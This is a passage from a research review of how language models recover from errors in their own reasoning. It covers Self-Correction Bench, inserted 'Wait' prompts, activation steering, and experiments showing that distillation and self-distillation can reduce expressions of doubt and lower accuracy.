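Different models make different mistakes, but inserting errors lets researchers test every model on the same one. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) also uses inserted errors to distinguish a model that can't fix an error from one that can but doesn't. In one condition, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer or solution. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and Tsui puts the same wrong text at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. In the paper's simplest example, 1 + 1 = 3, the model corrects the 3 when it comes from the user but ends its reply without correcting it when the 3 is in the model's own answer.

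Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

$$B=1-\frac{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in the model's own reply})}{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in the user's message})},$$

or zero if the denominator is zero. For example, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer to 65.2% of the word problems when the error came from the user and to 1.9% when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot there is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 0.97. A value of 0 does not mean that the model corrects everything. It means that the model does as well with its "own" errors as with the user's, which may still be badly.

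The benchmark has three datasets:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with an answer that is off by one or the wrong way round.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 word problems. GPT-4.1 put one mistake into each worked solution, and a second model checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that a language model really made.

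Tsui tested 14 models that don't reason at length before answering, and their average blind spot was 64.5%. Appending the single word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The underlying recovery rates, averaged over the 14 models, show how much room there was:

| Where the error stood | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
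| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

This is strong evidence of elicitation failure. The models had the knowledge to fix most of these errors, and they used it when given one word that didn't hint at where the error was. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the doubt that "Wait" expresses and how much from keeping the model writing, since a model may otherwise end its reply after a complete wrong answer. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. Tsui reports no test with a neutral word, which could have separated the two effects. Like the test of the cues that Kim and colleagues inserted into failed solutions, this one covers only wrong work, so the rate at which the word makes models spoil correct answers is unknown.

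Tsui used activation steering on two of the models, adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activations while it generates text. The direction was the average difference between the activations at the end of the error in the two conditions. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards its state when the error comes from the user raised its recovery rate on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%. Steering in a random direction with the same strength left the rate at 1.9%. Whether the model corrects the error therefore depends partly on how it represents who wrote the text or whose turn it is, though Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these two explanations. Appending "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work largely through a different mechanism.

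### Corrections in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the fine-tuning data. In five ordinary fine-tuning collections, the median example contained no reconsideration markers, and the 95th percentile was one. In two collections of solutions generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts aren't adjusted for length, and the reasoning models' solutions are far longer. The counts also don't fully separate the two kinds of data, since the median was also zero for s1K-1.1, a small collection used to train the s1.1 reasoning models.

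Tsui describes two of the five ordinary collections, OpenHermes 2.5 and Infinity-Instruct, as synthetic, meaning language models wrote much of the text. Fine-tuning on them amounts to off-policy distillation on clean solutions, which is the kind most likely to harm self-correction according to the theory. The marker counts fit that prediction but don't confirm it, because Tsui did not test a model before and after training on such a collection.

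Tsui ran the opposite experiment, training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short examples from one of the collections rich in corrections. Its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. This too is off-policy distillation, since reasoning models wrote the examples, and here the comparison is with the same model before training. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model didn't learn to fix these errors by studying similar problems. The 76.0% figure slightly overstates the improvement, because on GSM8K-SC the trained model also became worse at fixing the user's errors (55.6%, down from 65.2%), and that rate is the denominator of the blind spot. But its recovery from errors in its own reply, which doesn't depend on the denominator, rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

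The result on models' own errors is much weaker. Tsui took wrong solutions that three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters had produced and put them into the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. They had left all these errors uncorrected in their own replies, so the errors they fixed here are ones they could have fixed before but didn't. The other 90% or so are ambiguous. Some will be beyond the model's ability, and in others the model may accept the faulty step wherever it appears, because it generated that step. Some of the problems were also much harder than those in GSM8K. Without the two hardest sources in one of the collections, the share of right answers rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%. The 64.5% figure therefore applies to planted errors and is little evidence of how many everyday mistakes a model could fix but doesn't.

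### Distilled models in the benchmark

The 64.5% average is not a baseline for undistilled models, because Tsui doesn't sort the 14 by whether their developers trained them on a larger model's output. Two models outside the 14 are certainly distilled: R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek trained on 600,000 of R1's solutions. Tsui compared their blind spots with those of closely related undistilled models:

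| Model | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained on 5,306 examples | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The two distilled models' blind spots were 84.1% smaller on average. The 70-billion-parameter comparison is better because DeepSeek started from the exact Llama model in the row above. The two 8-billion-parameter models only share an ancestor, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which DeepSeek trained to make its model and Meta fine-tuned to make the Instruct version. In both pairs, recovery from errors in the model's own reply also rose in absolute terms. On GSM8K-SC, it rose from 27.5% to 91.6% between the larger models and from 1.9% to 59.9% between the smaller ones. Recovery also improved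 outside mathematics, rising from 12.7% to 95.0% between the larger models on a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them.

So distillation from a much larger teacher left this student far better at correcting planted errors than it was before. This contradicts the general claim that distillation removes self-correction, at least for off-policy distillation on text full of corrections. The students may still fall short of their teacher. Averaged over the three datasets, a later version of R1 recovered from 90.8% of errors in its own reply, the 70-billion-parameter student from 80.7% and the 8-billion-parameter student from 51.7%. The larger student did hardly better when the error came from the user (82.4%), so its shortfall looks like a general weakness at correcting errors. The smaller student corrected 69.6% of the user's errors, so some elicitation failure remained. Most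 of that gap comes from the trivial questions, where it fixed 90.6% of the user's errors but only 46.2% of those in its own reply.

A distilled model might also reach the right answer because it remembers the problem. GSM8K is public, and solutions to its problems could be in the training text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a control for this. GPT-5 changes the numbers, names and setting of each problem, and the researchers then corrupt the reasoning on the new version. Self-Correction Bench uses the published problems. Memory would help a model correct the user's errors as well as its own, so it can't easily explain a smaller blind spot, but it could inflate the recovery rates.

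### Unhelpful thoughts in long reasoning

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recover from whole passages of unhelpful reasoning. They put such a passage at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The passages were of four kinds: rambling with no content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and reasoning about the right question that ends in a wrong answer. The main tests covered five R1-Distill models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming.

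When the researchers asked the models about these passages, most models recognised the rambling and the unrelated reasoning as unhelpful, and larger models did better. All did badly with passages that reached a wrong answer. They were much better at approving correct reasoning than at rejecting incorrect reasoning, which suggests a bias towards approval. When the researchers inserted the same passages into the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell for every kind of passage, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. Models that could reliably identify a passage as irrelevant often continued its line of reasoning anyway.

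The smallest models sometimes recovered best. When the reasoning began with a short unrelated passage, a tenth of its full length, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the 70-billion-parameter one. Larger models were more likely to follow the passage. The smaller models' advantage shrank as the passages got longer. The same pattern appeared in the fine-tuned s1.1 models and in EXAONE Deep, a family from LG that Yang and colleagues describe as trained with reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs). Because the pattern appears in both kinds of family, distillation probably doesn't cause it. But size can help or hurt recovery, depending on the disturbance, so a comparison between a large teacher and a small student can't correct for size by assuming that the larger model should do better.

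The failures of the 70-billion-parameter model are another reason not to rely on counting reconsideration markers. In 28 of the 30 failures the researchers read, the model continued with the unrelated topic. In 29 of the 30, it reconsidered something, but only details within the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after passages with a wrong answer and after full-length passages about an altered question, and by 2 to 13 points in the other cases. In those first two cases, the models still recovered at most about half of their undisturbed accuracy. A general instruction to watch for mistakes changed almost nothing. If these models can recover fully, neither prompt was enough to make them do so.

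von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found far better recovery, and the difference in design probably explains why. They let nine reasoning models, several of them R1-Distill models, begin with their own correct reasoning and then disturbed it at one of five points. Most of the disturbances affected only the latest step, for instance by adding a wrong inference, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models still had a good deal of sound reasoning to return to, unless the disturbance came very early. The researchers sampled eight continuations and counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five reached the right answer. Most models were close to perfect, and larger ones generally did better.

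The most consistently harmful change was having another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, without adding any error. In the reasoning that followed, the share of sentences expressing doubt was about half its usual level, and accuracy fell. This happened without any training, so it isn't an effect of distillation. But it suggests that models imitate a confident style when their context contains one, and that this can make them less accurate.

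### Separating recovery from ordinary weakness

The weakest model in this test was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is both distilled and the smallest. To find out whether its earlier reasoning or its ability to continue was at fault, von Recum and colleagues had models continue each other's disturbed reasoning. Recovery depended almost entirely on which model continued. QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model, was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued the small model's reasoning and on 99.3% when it continued its own. The small model was robust on 67.1% of problems when it continued QwQ-32B's reasoning and on 65.3% when it continued its own.

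It is still unclear how much of the small model's shortfall comes from poor recovery. The researchers kept only problems that every model had solved at least once. A model that solves a problem six times in ten could pass that filter, but even without a disturbance it would get at least five of eight answers right only 59% of the time. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) uses a stricter filter, keeping 200 questions that each of its 15 models solved in all eight attempts. The same model would pass that filter less than 2% of the time.

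A more direct check is to measure how often a model can finish a correct partial solution. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models the first quarter, half or three quarters of 1,000 correct solutions by a teacher. The 0.6-billion-parameter model completed 71.0% of them correctly, the 1.7-billion model 85.5%, and the 4-billion model 91.9%. They call this "recovery", but the partial solutions contained no errors, so it serves better as a baseline. If the smallest and largest of these models both reached the right answer from 60% of faulty beginnings, their recovery rates would be equal, but the errors would have lowered the smallest model's success rate by 11 points and the largest's by 32.

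### Comparisons without an undistilled twin

Most of these experiments include distilled models but not the same models before distillation. Without that comparison, poor recovery in a distilled model doesn't show that distillation caused it, though good recovery is still evidence that distillation doesn't always remove self-correction. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, the smallest R1-Distill model recovers worst, but the Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to make it might have done even worse.

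One set of scores from the same study could easily mislead because there is no otherwise identical model trained without distillation to compare against. Before disturbing any reasoning, von Recum and colleagues tested whether models could find the first wrong step in solutions written by other models. On logical deduction problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B found it 31.4% of the time, while QwQ-32B, which is the same size, found it 66.9% of the time. On a word-sorting task, they scored 30.7% and 53.2%. GPT-4, an older model that doesn't reason at length, beat the distilled model on both tasks, with 40.7% and 35.0%. But on multistep arithmetic, the two 32-billion-parameter models were almost level, at 89.4% and 90.3%.

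These numbers could reflect damage from distillation that spares arithmetic. But the student may have lost nothing. R1's solutions may have taught it to check arithmetic but little else, or QwQ's own training may have added a skill that neither model began with. The score of the Qwen model from which DeepSeek made the student would help to tell these cases apart, but von Recum and colleagues did not test that model.

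## Experiments in which distillation suppresses reconsideration

A model trained on text that contains little doubt can stop expressing doubt. Several experiments show this by comparing the same model before and after training, which mostly wasn't possible in the tests on existing models. In most of these experiments the teacher and student are the same model, so compression can't explain the change. Most also count words such as "wait" or score final answers, and neither method directly measures how many errors a model corrects.

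### Corrections prompted by doubt alone

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs* counted corrected solutions from ten models, including the 44 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 731 from DeepSeek's distilled model. Kim and colleagues had each model solve 600 mathematics problems eight times. GPT-5, the judge, also classified corrections as reactive if they followed a visible error and proactive if doubt alone prompted them.

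| Model | Reactive corrections | Proactive corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 19 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 23 | 2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 475 | 256 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 471 | 209 |
| Qwen3-8B | 576 | 179 |
| Qwen3-14B | 484 | 138 |

The last four are reasoning models. Kim and colleagues also compared each model's *direct fluency*, the share of its solutions that were right without any correction, with the share that contained a correction prompted by doubt. The ordinary models rarely made such corrections, however fluent they were, while the reasoning models made them much more often. So direct fluency doesn't seem to lead to doubt-driven correction. Both R1-Distill models often corrected themselves this way, which is further evidence against the claim that distillation generally removes self-correction.

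The counts leave out how often each model went wrong, so they aren't repair rates. For five ordinary models, the paper also counts wrong final answers, which allows a rough estimate. Qwen3-8B-Base gave 1,987 wrong final answers and corrected itself 22 times, so it repaired about 1% of the solutions that went wrong. The other four repaired between 0.4% and 1.8%. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same group later published accuracies on these tests that imply about 600 wrong answers in 4,800 attempts. It corrected 731 solutions, so its repair rate was roughly 55%. The sampling settings may have differed, and a model that writes at length probably takes more wrong turns that are easy to reverse, but neither is likely to explain most of the gap between 1% and 55%.

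Most of the doubts were false alarms. On average, 24.4% came when the solution had really gone wrong, but the share varied by model: 37.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 23.9% for the 32-billion-parameter version, 20.5% for Qwen3-8B and 15.8% for Qwen3-14B. Kim and colleagues conclude that the R1-Distill models are better calibrated, but these figures don't show that. If a model is on a wrong path 37% of the time, doubts scattered at random will be right 37% of the time. The smaller R1-Distill model may have the highest figure because it goes wrong more often. To show that the models are more likely to express doubt when they are wrong, one would also need to know how often they were on a wrong path when they expressed no doubt.

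A doubt that is usually mistaken can still be worth having if checking it takes little compute and rarely spoils a right answer. Kim and colleagues argue that many errors never produce a visible contradiction, so a model that often doubts itself needlessly is better than one that never does. GPT-5 classed 58% of the ordinary models' wrong answers as "collapse", such as looping, drifting to another problem or inventing theorems. Some of these failures do leave plenty of evidence that something is wrong, such as a solution that repeats the same identity for 200 steps, but the model doesn't act on it.

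Ordinary models can act on an added sentence of doubt. Kim and colleagues cut off failed solutions from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base after 20, 50, 80 or 90% of their length, added such a sentence, and recovered around 15% of them. The wording mattered little. "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" worked almost as well as "Wait, is that correct?", although it contains no request to check the work. Like Self-Correction Bench with its "Wait", the study didn't test a neutral phrase, so part of the effect may come from keeping the model writing.

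### Training a model on its own confident solutions

Kim and colleagues first tested whether expressing doubt affects the accuracy of models that do it often. They blocked two R1-Distill models from generating nine reconsideration markers, and accuracy fell by around 10%. The models partly got around the block by writing "hold on" for "wait" or "on closer look" for "actually", so the test probably understates the effect of removing all expressions of doubt.

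The researchers then tried to train the habit away. They told each model to proceed "without expressing uncertainty or doubt", kept 800 of its solutions that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned it on them. This is off-policy self-distillation, so the model's size doesn't change. They tested the models on AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American school mathematics competition.

| Model | Before | After | Problems lost, of 30 |
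|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 11 |

All five models got worse even though every training solution was correct. However, the largest loss, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's drop from 80.0% to 43.3%, may be mostly an artefact of *temperature*, which sets how randomly a model picks its next token. Kim and colleagues report each original model's score at the temperature that gave the best result. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 80.0% at a temperature of 0.7 but 50.0% at zero, where it always picks the likeliest token. They usually used zero for scores from a single attempt, and they give no other temperature for the models trained on solutions without expressions of doubt. If they used zero for those models too, the fair comparison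 is 50.0% with 43.3%, a loss of two problems.

The change in behaviour is more informative than these scores. After training, the reasoning models made fewer corrections prompted by doubt and moved into the part of the plot that the ordinary models occupied. They also gave more wrong final answers. Since they corrected fewer errors this way and left more uncorrected, the share of errors repaired by doubt-driven correction must have fallen. This experiment comes closer than any other in this section to measuring a loss of self-correction. However, its judge identifies corrections from what the model writes, so it would miss any that the model made silently. Kim and colleagues also didn't insert "Wait, is that correct?" into the trained models' solutions, which would have helped to show whether the models had lost the ability to correct themselves or just weren't using it.

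Kim and colleagues trained several models on LIMO, a public set of 800 solutions written by R1 and two other reasoning models, in which "wait" appears an average of 77 times per solution. Training multiplied the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and the two Qwen3 base models by up to 2.6, but other models of similar size and starting accuracy got much worse. Before training, these other models had given words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" very low probability, and Kim and colleagues think this kept them from taking up the habit of reconsidering. If so, a student may fail to learn self-correction from a teacher that demonstrates it constantly, because the demonstrations are too unlike anything the student would write.

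### What a teacher that knows the answer passes on

Showing a model the solution is a more natural way to get confident text than instructing it to avoid doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim and colleagues study this method. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts, and varied what else they gave it. The last column is the marker count divided by the length.

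| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens | Markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The final write-up of a correct solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A solution it had rewritten with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

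When the model was given the full solution, it wrote a twentieth as many markers. Most of that drop came from length, since its solutions were a seventh as long. Markers were also a third as frequent per token.

To test how such text affects a student, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model separately on two sets of its own correct solutions, 800 written with the full solution in view and 800 written unaided. AMC23 is an easier competition than AIME, and MATH500 is a set of 500 varied problems.

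| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.79% | 37.92% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
| Trained on unaided solutions | 51.04% | 40.00% | 87.66% | 90.93% |
| Trained on solutions written with the answer in view | 20.21% | 12.71% | 57.03% | 65.52% |

Training on unaided solutions barely changed the scores, so the damage isn't a general effect of fine-tuning a model on its own text. The earlier experiment had no such control. But the two training sets differ in more than how much doubt they express. The solutions written with the answer in view averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones about 12,000, so the model may simply have learnt to stop early. The shorter solutions may also skip work. If a model can see that 17 × 24 is 408, it can write down the right partial products without calculating them. A student that copies this style will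 state numbers it hasn't worked out, and will make more mistakes whether or not it ever writes "wait".

On-policy self-distillation does similar damage, even though the student writes the text itself. Kim and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several solutions to a problem and favours the correct ones. After GRPO, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved slightly on AIME24, from 54.7% to 56.0%. After self-distillation with the full solution, it lost about 40% of its original score. The loss was smaller when the teacher saw only the final write-up. With their long reasoning switched on, Qwen3-1.7B lost 45.9% and Qwen3-8B lost 12.1%. Kim and colleagues suggest that small models may depend more on expressing doubt, but two models from one family are weak evidence for this. To check that the markers weren't misleading, they had GPT-5.4 count every expression of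 uncertainty in the solutions. It found 21.4 per solution before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after self-distillation.

Training with the informed teacher still lowered accuracy substantially when the teacher was asked to express more uncertainty. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was told to solve the problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible. It averaged 31.4 uncertainty markers in 3,098 tokens, or 10.1 per 1,000, which is more than twice the informed teacher's rate without the request and over two thirds of the unaided rate. So the rarity of doubt can't be the whole explanation for the loss of accuracy. The teacher still had the answer, and its text was a quarter as long as unaided text.

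Kim and colleagues also tested the suppression of doubt without an informed teacher. GRPO normally makes every token of a successful solution more likely, but they changed it to make ten markers of doubt less likely even when the solution was right. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B again wrote shorter solutions and became less accurate, though not as much as under self-distillation. Neither a hidden solution nor skipped work can explain this, so it is the strongest evidence here that suppressing the words does harm by itself. But because the solutions also got shorter, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length. The training also penalized "check" and "might" wherever they appeared, including where the model was about to do something useful.

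### Why the same training can raise scores

In other experiments, self-distillation makes models' answers shorter, less hesitant and more accurate. Kim and colleagues describe earlier results of this kind in chemistry and programming, and point out that those tasks had little variety. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. The programming set has 131 problems, all used for both training and testing. The mathematics set, by contrast, has 14,000 problems, none of which appear in the tests.

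They checked this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning switched off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made solutions up to eight times shorter. With 512, it scored lower than GRPO even on the training problems. Self-distillation lowered scores on AIME24 and MATH500 the most when there were the fewest training problems, and the model stayed below its starting score even after training on the full set.

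Narrow training alone doesn't explain the decline. After GRPO on a single problem, the model soon stopped improving on the new tests but didn't show the same decline. Kim and colleagues think doubt is redundant on familiar problems but useful on unfamiliar ones, where a first approach is more likely to fail. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that had learnt to skip steps it could do without only on the training problems. In either case, the model's score on the trained task wouldn't reveal the loss.

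### A larger teacher with and without the solution

All the experiments so far keep the model the same size. In one experiment from *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, both reasoning models. They ran on-policy distillation twice, first with a teacher that saw only the problem, then with one that also saw a full worked solution. Accuracy is averaged over 90 problems from three competitions, with 16 attempts per problem.

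| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | Markers, share of all tokens | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 37.2% | 1.080% | 3.85 |
| After ordinary on-policy distillation | 39.2% | 1.074% | 3.79 |
| After distillation from a teacher that saw the solution | 35.0% | 0.850% | 2.54 |

Ordinary distillation from a larger model left reconsideration almost unchanged and raised accuracy by only two points, with a slight drop on one of the three competitions. Giving the teacher privileged context reversed the gain and made "wait" a third less common. Both runs trained only on the first 4,096 tokens of each solution, so that limit can't explain the difference between them. When the student served as its own informed teacher, accuracy fell further, to 30.8%. Of the experiments in this section, this one bears most directly on whether compression itself removes reconsideration, and it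 gives no sign that it does.

Kaur and colleagues also show how the informed teacher discourages reconsideration. They compared the probabilities that the student and each teacher gave to the words in text the student had already written. In a solution that ended wrong, the student wrote "But wait". The informed teacher gave "But" about a seventh of the student's probability and "wait" less than a hundredth, so training would make both words less likely where they might have led to a correction. The teacher gave higher probabilities to words that continued the argument. In a solution that ended right, it also gave lower probabilities to "but" and "Maybe". The three passages were hand-picked, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

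A teacher model that is given the answer has little need to go back and check, so it may assign low probability to expressions of doubt. The training objective then pushes the student to express less doubt too. The theoretical case for on-policy distillation assumed that the teacher would show the student how to recover from its own mistakes. But a teacher that has the answer can be a poor guide to how a student without the answer would reach it.

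When Kaur and colleagues applied the same training with each model as its own informed teacher, average accuracy fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points in all five reasoning models they tried. They also compared 7,200 matched pairs of solutions from before and after training. Per 1,000 tokens, words for checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35, words for backtracking from 6.45 to 6.29, and words for hedging from 3.79 to 3.62. The last two changes are only 2% and 4%, and declines that small seem unlikely to account for most of the lost accuracy. The solutions' length changed much more. With a limit of about 38,000 tokens, training with full solutions cut the average length by about a fifth.

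The damage also depended on the token limit. The trained models matched or beat the originals when solutions were capped at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but only matched or trailed them at limits of 32,000 or more, because the originals improved more with the extra tokens. The damage was milder when the teacher saw only the final answer. The trained models seem to have lost the long search that reasoning models use when a first attempt fails. That search includes self-correction, but also trying a second method. Kaur and colleagues say that their measurements don't establish why accuracy fell.

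### Short, clean solutions in chemistry

In theory, distillation is most likely to suppress reconsideration when a student learns from short, clean solutions by a much stronger teacher. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, ran almost exactly this experiment, though for another purpose. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a chemical reaction, using Kimi K3's explanations of 40,000 reactions. They showed Kimi the product of each reaction and asked it to write a concise explanation of 150 to 300 words under fixed headings. Only 11% of its explanations contained a backtracking phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider".

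Before training, Qwen3-8B used such a phrase in every solution. Afterwards it used one in 13% of solutions, at a rate of 0.27 phrases per 1,000 tokens. Two further stages, in which it trained on its own successful solutions, raised the share only to 15%. This is a clear case of off-policy distillation removing the outward habit of reconsidering. The cause must be the training text rather than compression, because the student's size didn't change. That text lacked backtracking either because Kimi could see the product or because it had to be brief, and Aneesh and colleagues can't tell which.

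However, accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%. Before distillation, the model reconsidered in every solution and still got almost nothing right. The experiment therefore can't show that distillation removed a working ability to correct errors in chemistry, because the model had hardly any such ability to begin with.

Instructing the trained model to consider alternatives raised its rate of backtracking phrases from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens but didn't improve its accuracy. Accuracy was 28.0% after a neutral request to review its answer, compared with 29.0% for a fresh attempt without that request. Across the stages of training, such reviews made 3 to 6% of right answers wrong. Together, these figures imply that the model could have corrected only about 1% of its wrong answers. When told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the model abandoned 22 to 32% of its right answers and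 corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. This test involves outside feedback rather than self-correction, but it suggests that the model changed answers because someone told it to, not because it had found a mistake.

These reviews were a hard test because the software removed the model's reasoning from the conversation before the second turn, so the model saw only its previous answer and had no faulty step to look for. Aneesh and colleagues didn't run the same requests on the untrained model, but its accuracy was only 1.2%, so the comparison would have meant little. They hypothesize that the missing skill is knowing when and how to revise, since the training text almost never showed it.

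Training on the same text did no visible harm to a larger student. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 26.3% to 79.0% after training on Kimi's explanations, well above the 57.4% that Kimi scored when it couldn't see the product. Before training, fewer than half of Qwen's attempts reached an answer within the token limit, and afterwards it answered within a few hundred tokens. The analysis of backtracking covers only the smaller student, so it is unknown how the larger one handles its errors.

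### Where small students store the habit

If distillation can add or remove these behaviours so quickly, they might occupy a small part of what the student learns. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, looked for that part in students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They are a different group from the one behind the studies of doubt. Each of their teachers was a blend of two models, a reasoning model and one that answers briefly, with weights

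$$\theta_T(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_R+\lambda\,\theta_I .$$

At λ = 0 the teacher is the reasoning model θ<sub>R</sub>, and at λ = 1 it is the brief one, θ<sub>I</sub>. At some point as λ rises, the teacher stops writing out its reasoning. The students learned off-policy, from the teacher's correct solutions to mathematics problems. Training kept each student's original weights fixed and added an *adapter*, a compact set of changes along 16 directions in each layer, so the changes from different teachers can be compared.

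Adapters from teachers that still reasoned at length had 5 to 8 of these 16 directions roughly in common. Adapters from later teachers had largely left them. The researchers then removed the shared directions from a student that had learned from the pure reasoning model. If Δ*W* is the change that training made to a layer and the columns of *V* are the shared directions, the edited change is

$$\Delta W'=(I-VV^{\top})\,\Delta W .$$

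The results are averages over three pairs of teachers and three students, on 200 mathematics problems.

| Student | Markers per 1,000 words | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9% |
| Trained on the reasoning model's solutions | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9% |
| The same, with the shared directions removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7% |
| The same, not edited but cut off at a similar length | 15.0 | 1,076 | 16.0% |
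| Trained on the brief model's solutions | 1.6 | 1,218 | 24.3% |

Distillation had taught these students to use words that signal reconsideration, such as "wait", but had halved their accuracy. Removing the shared directions eliminated these words and restored most of the accuracy. Cutting solutions off at the same length without removing the directions restored little, so length alone doesn't explain the recovery. The trained students got stuck in loops in 14 to 80% of their solutions, depending on the student and teacher, and their use of "wait" mostly prolonged a solution without finishing it.

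The researchers also restored the habit by adding the shared directions at double strength to students of the brief teacher. Early markers returned in all nine combinations of teachers and student, but these students finished only 13.5% of their solutions with one pair of teachers and 0.1% with the other two, compared with 83 to 95% before.

The shared directions may not be specific to reconsideration. For two of the three pairs of teachers, removing an equal amount of the adapter's strongest directions usually had nearly the same effect as removing the shared ones, so either edit may just have undone most of what the student had learned. Doubt and length diverged for only one pair. With a slight blend, its teacher kept the format of long reasoning but wrote solutions half as long, with about a third of the markers, and the students' adapters kept about half of the shared directions. Even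 in that pair, the directions combined format, length and doubt. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* locates the change but doesn't isolate self-correction within it, and students this small may be a special case.

### Do fewer markers mean less correction?

A student can write "wait" less often because it makes fewer mistakes. In the two-state model, suppose that distillation lowers the error rate *e* from 0.001 to 0.0001 and leaves the return probability *r* at 0.01. The student now corrects itself about a tenth as often, although it is just as likely to recover from any given error. To someone counting only markers such as "wait", this would look like a severe loss of self-correction.

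Something like this probably happens when training leads a model to do in its weights what it used to do in writing. A student trained on enough products of two-digit numbers may write an answer such as 408 directly, where it once wrote out and checked each partial product. When Qwen3-8B trained on at most 128 problems, its solutions to those problems became up to eight times shorter while its scores on them rose quickly, so it evidently didn't need most of the writing there. But its scores on new competition problems fell, which shows that it had learned something specific to the training problems rather than a general ability to reason without writing.

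Moving reasoning into the weights also changes which mistakes a model can correct. A model that has written "17 × 4 = 58" can reread that line later and redo it. It can't do this for a mistake made while computing a single token, because only the result is written down, though it can still retry the whole problem. A student may therefore become more accurate on average and still have fewer ways to recover from mistakes. None of these experiments tests this directly, but the chemistry student was in much the same position, since it saw only its previous answer when asked to review it, and it corrected almost none of its mistakes.

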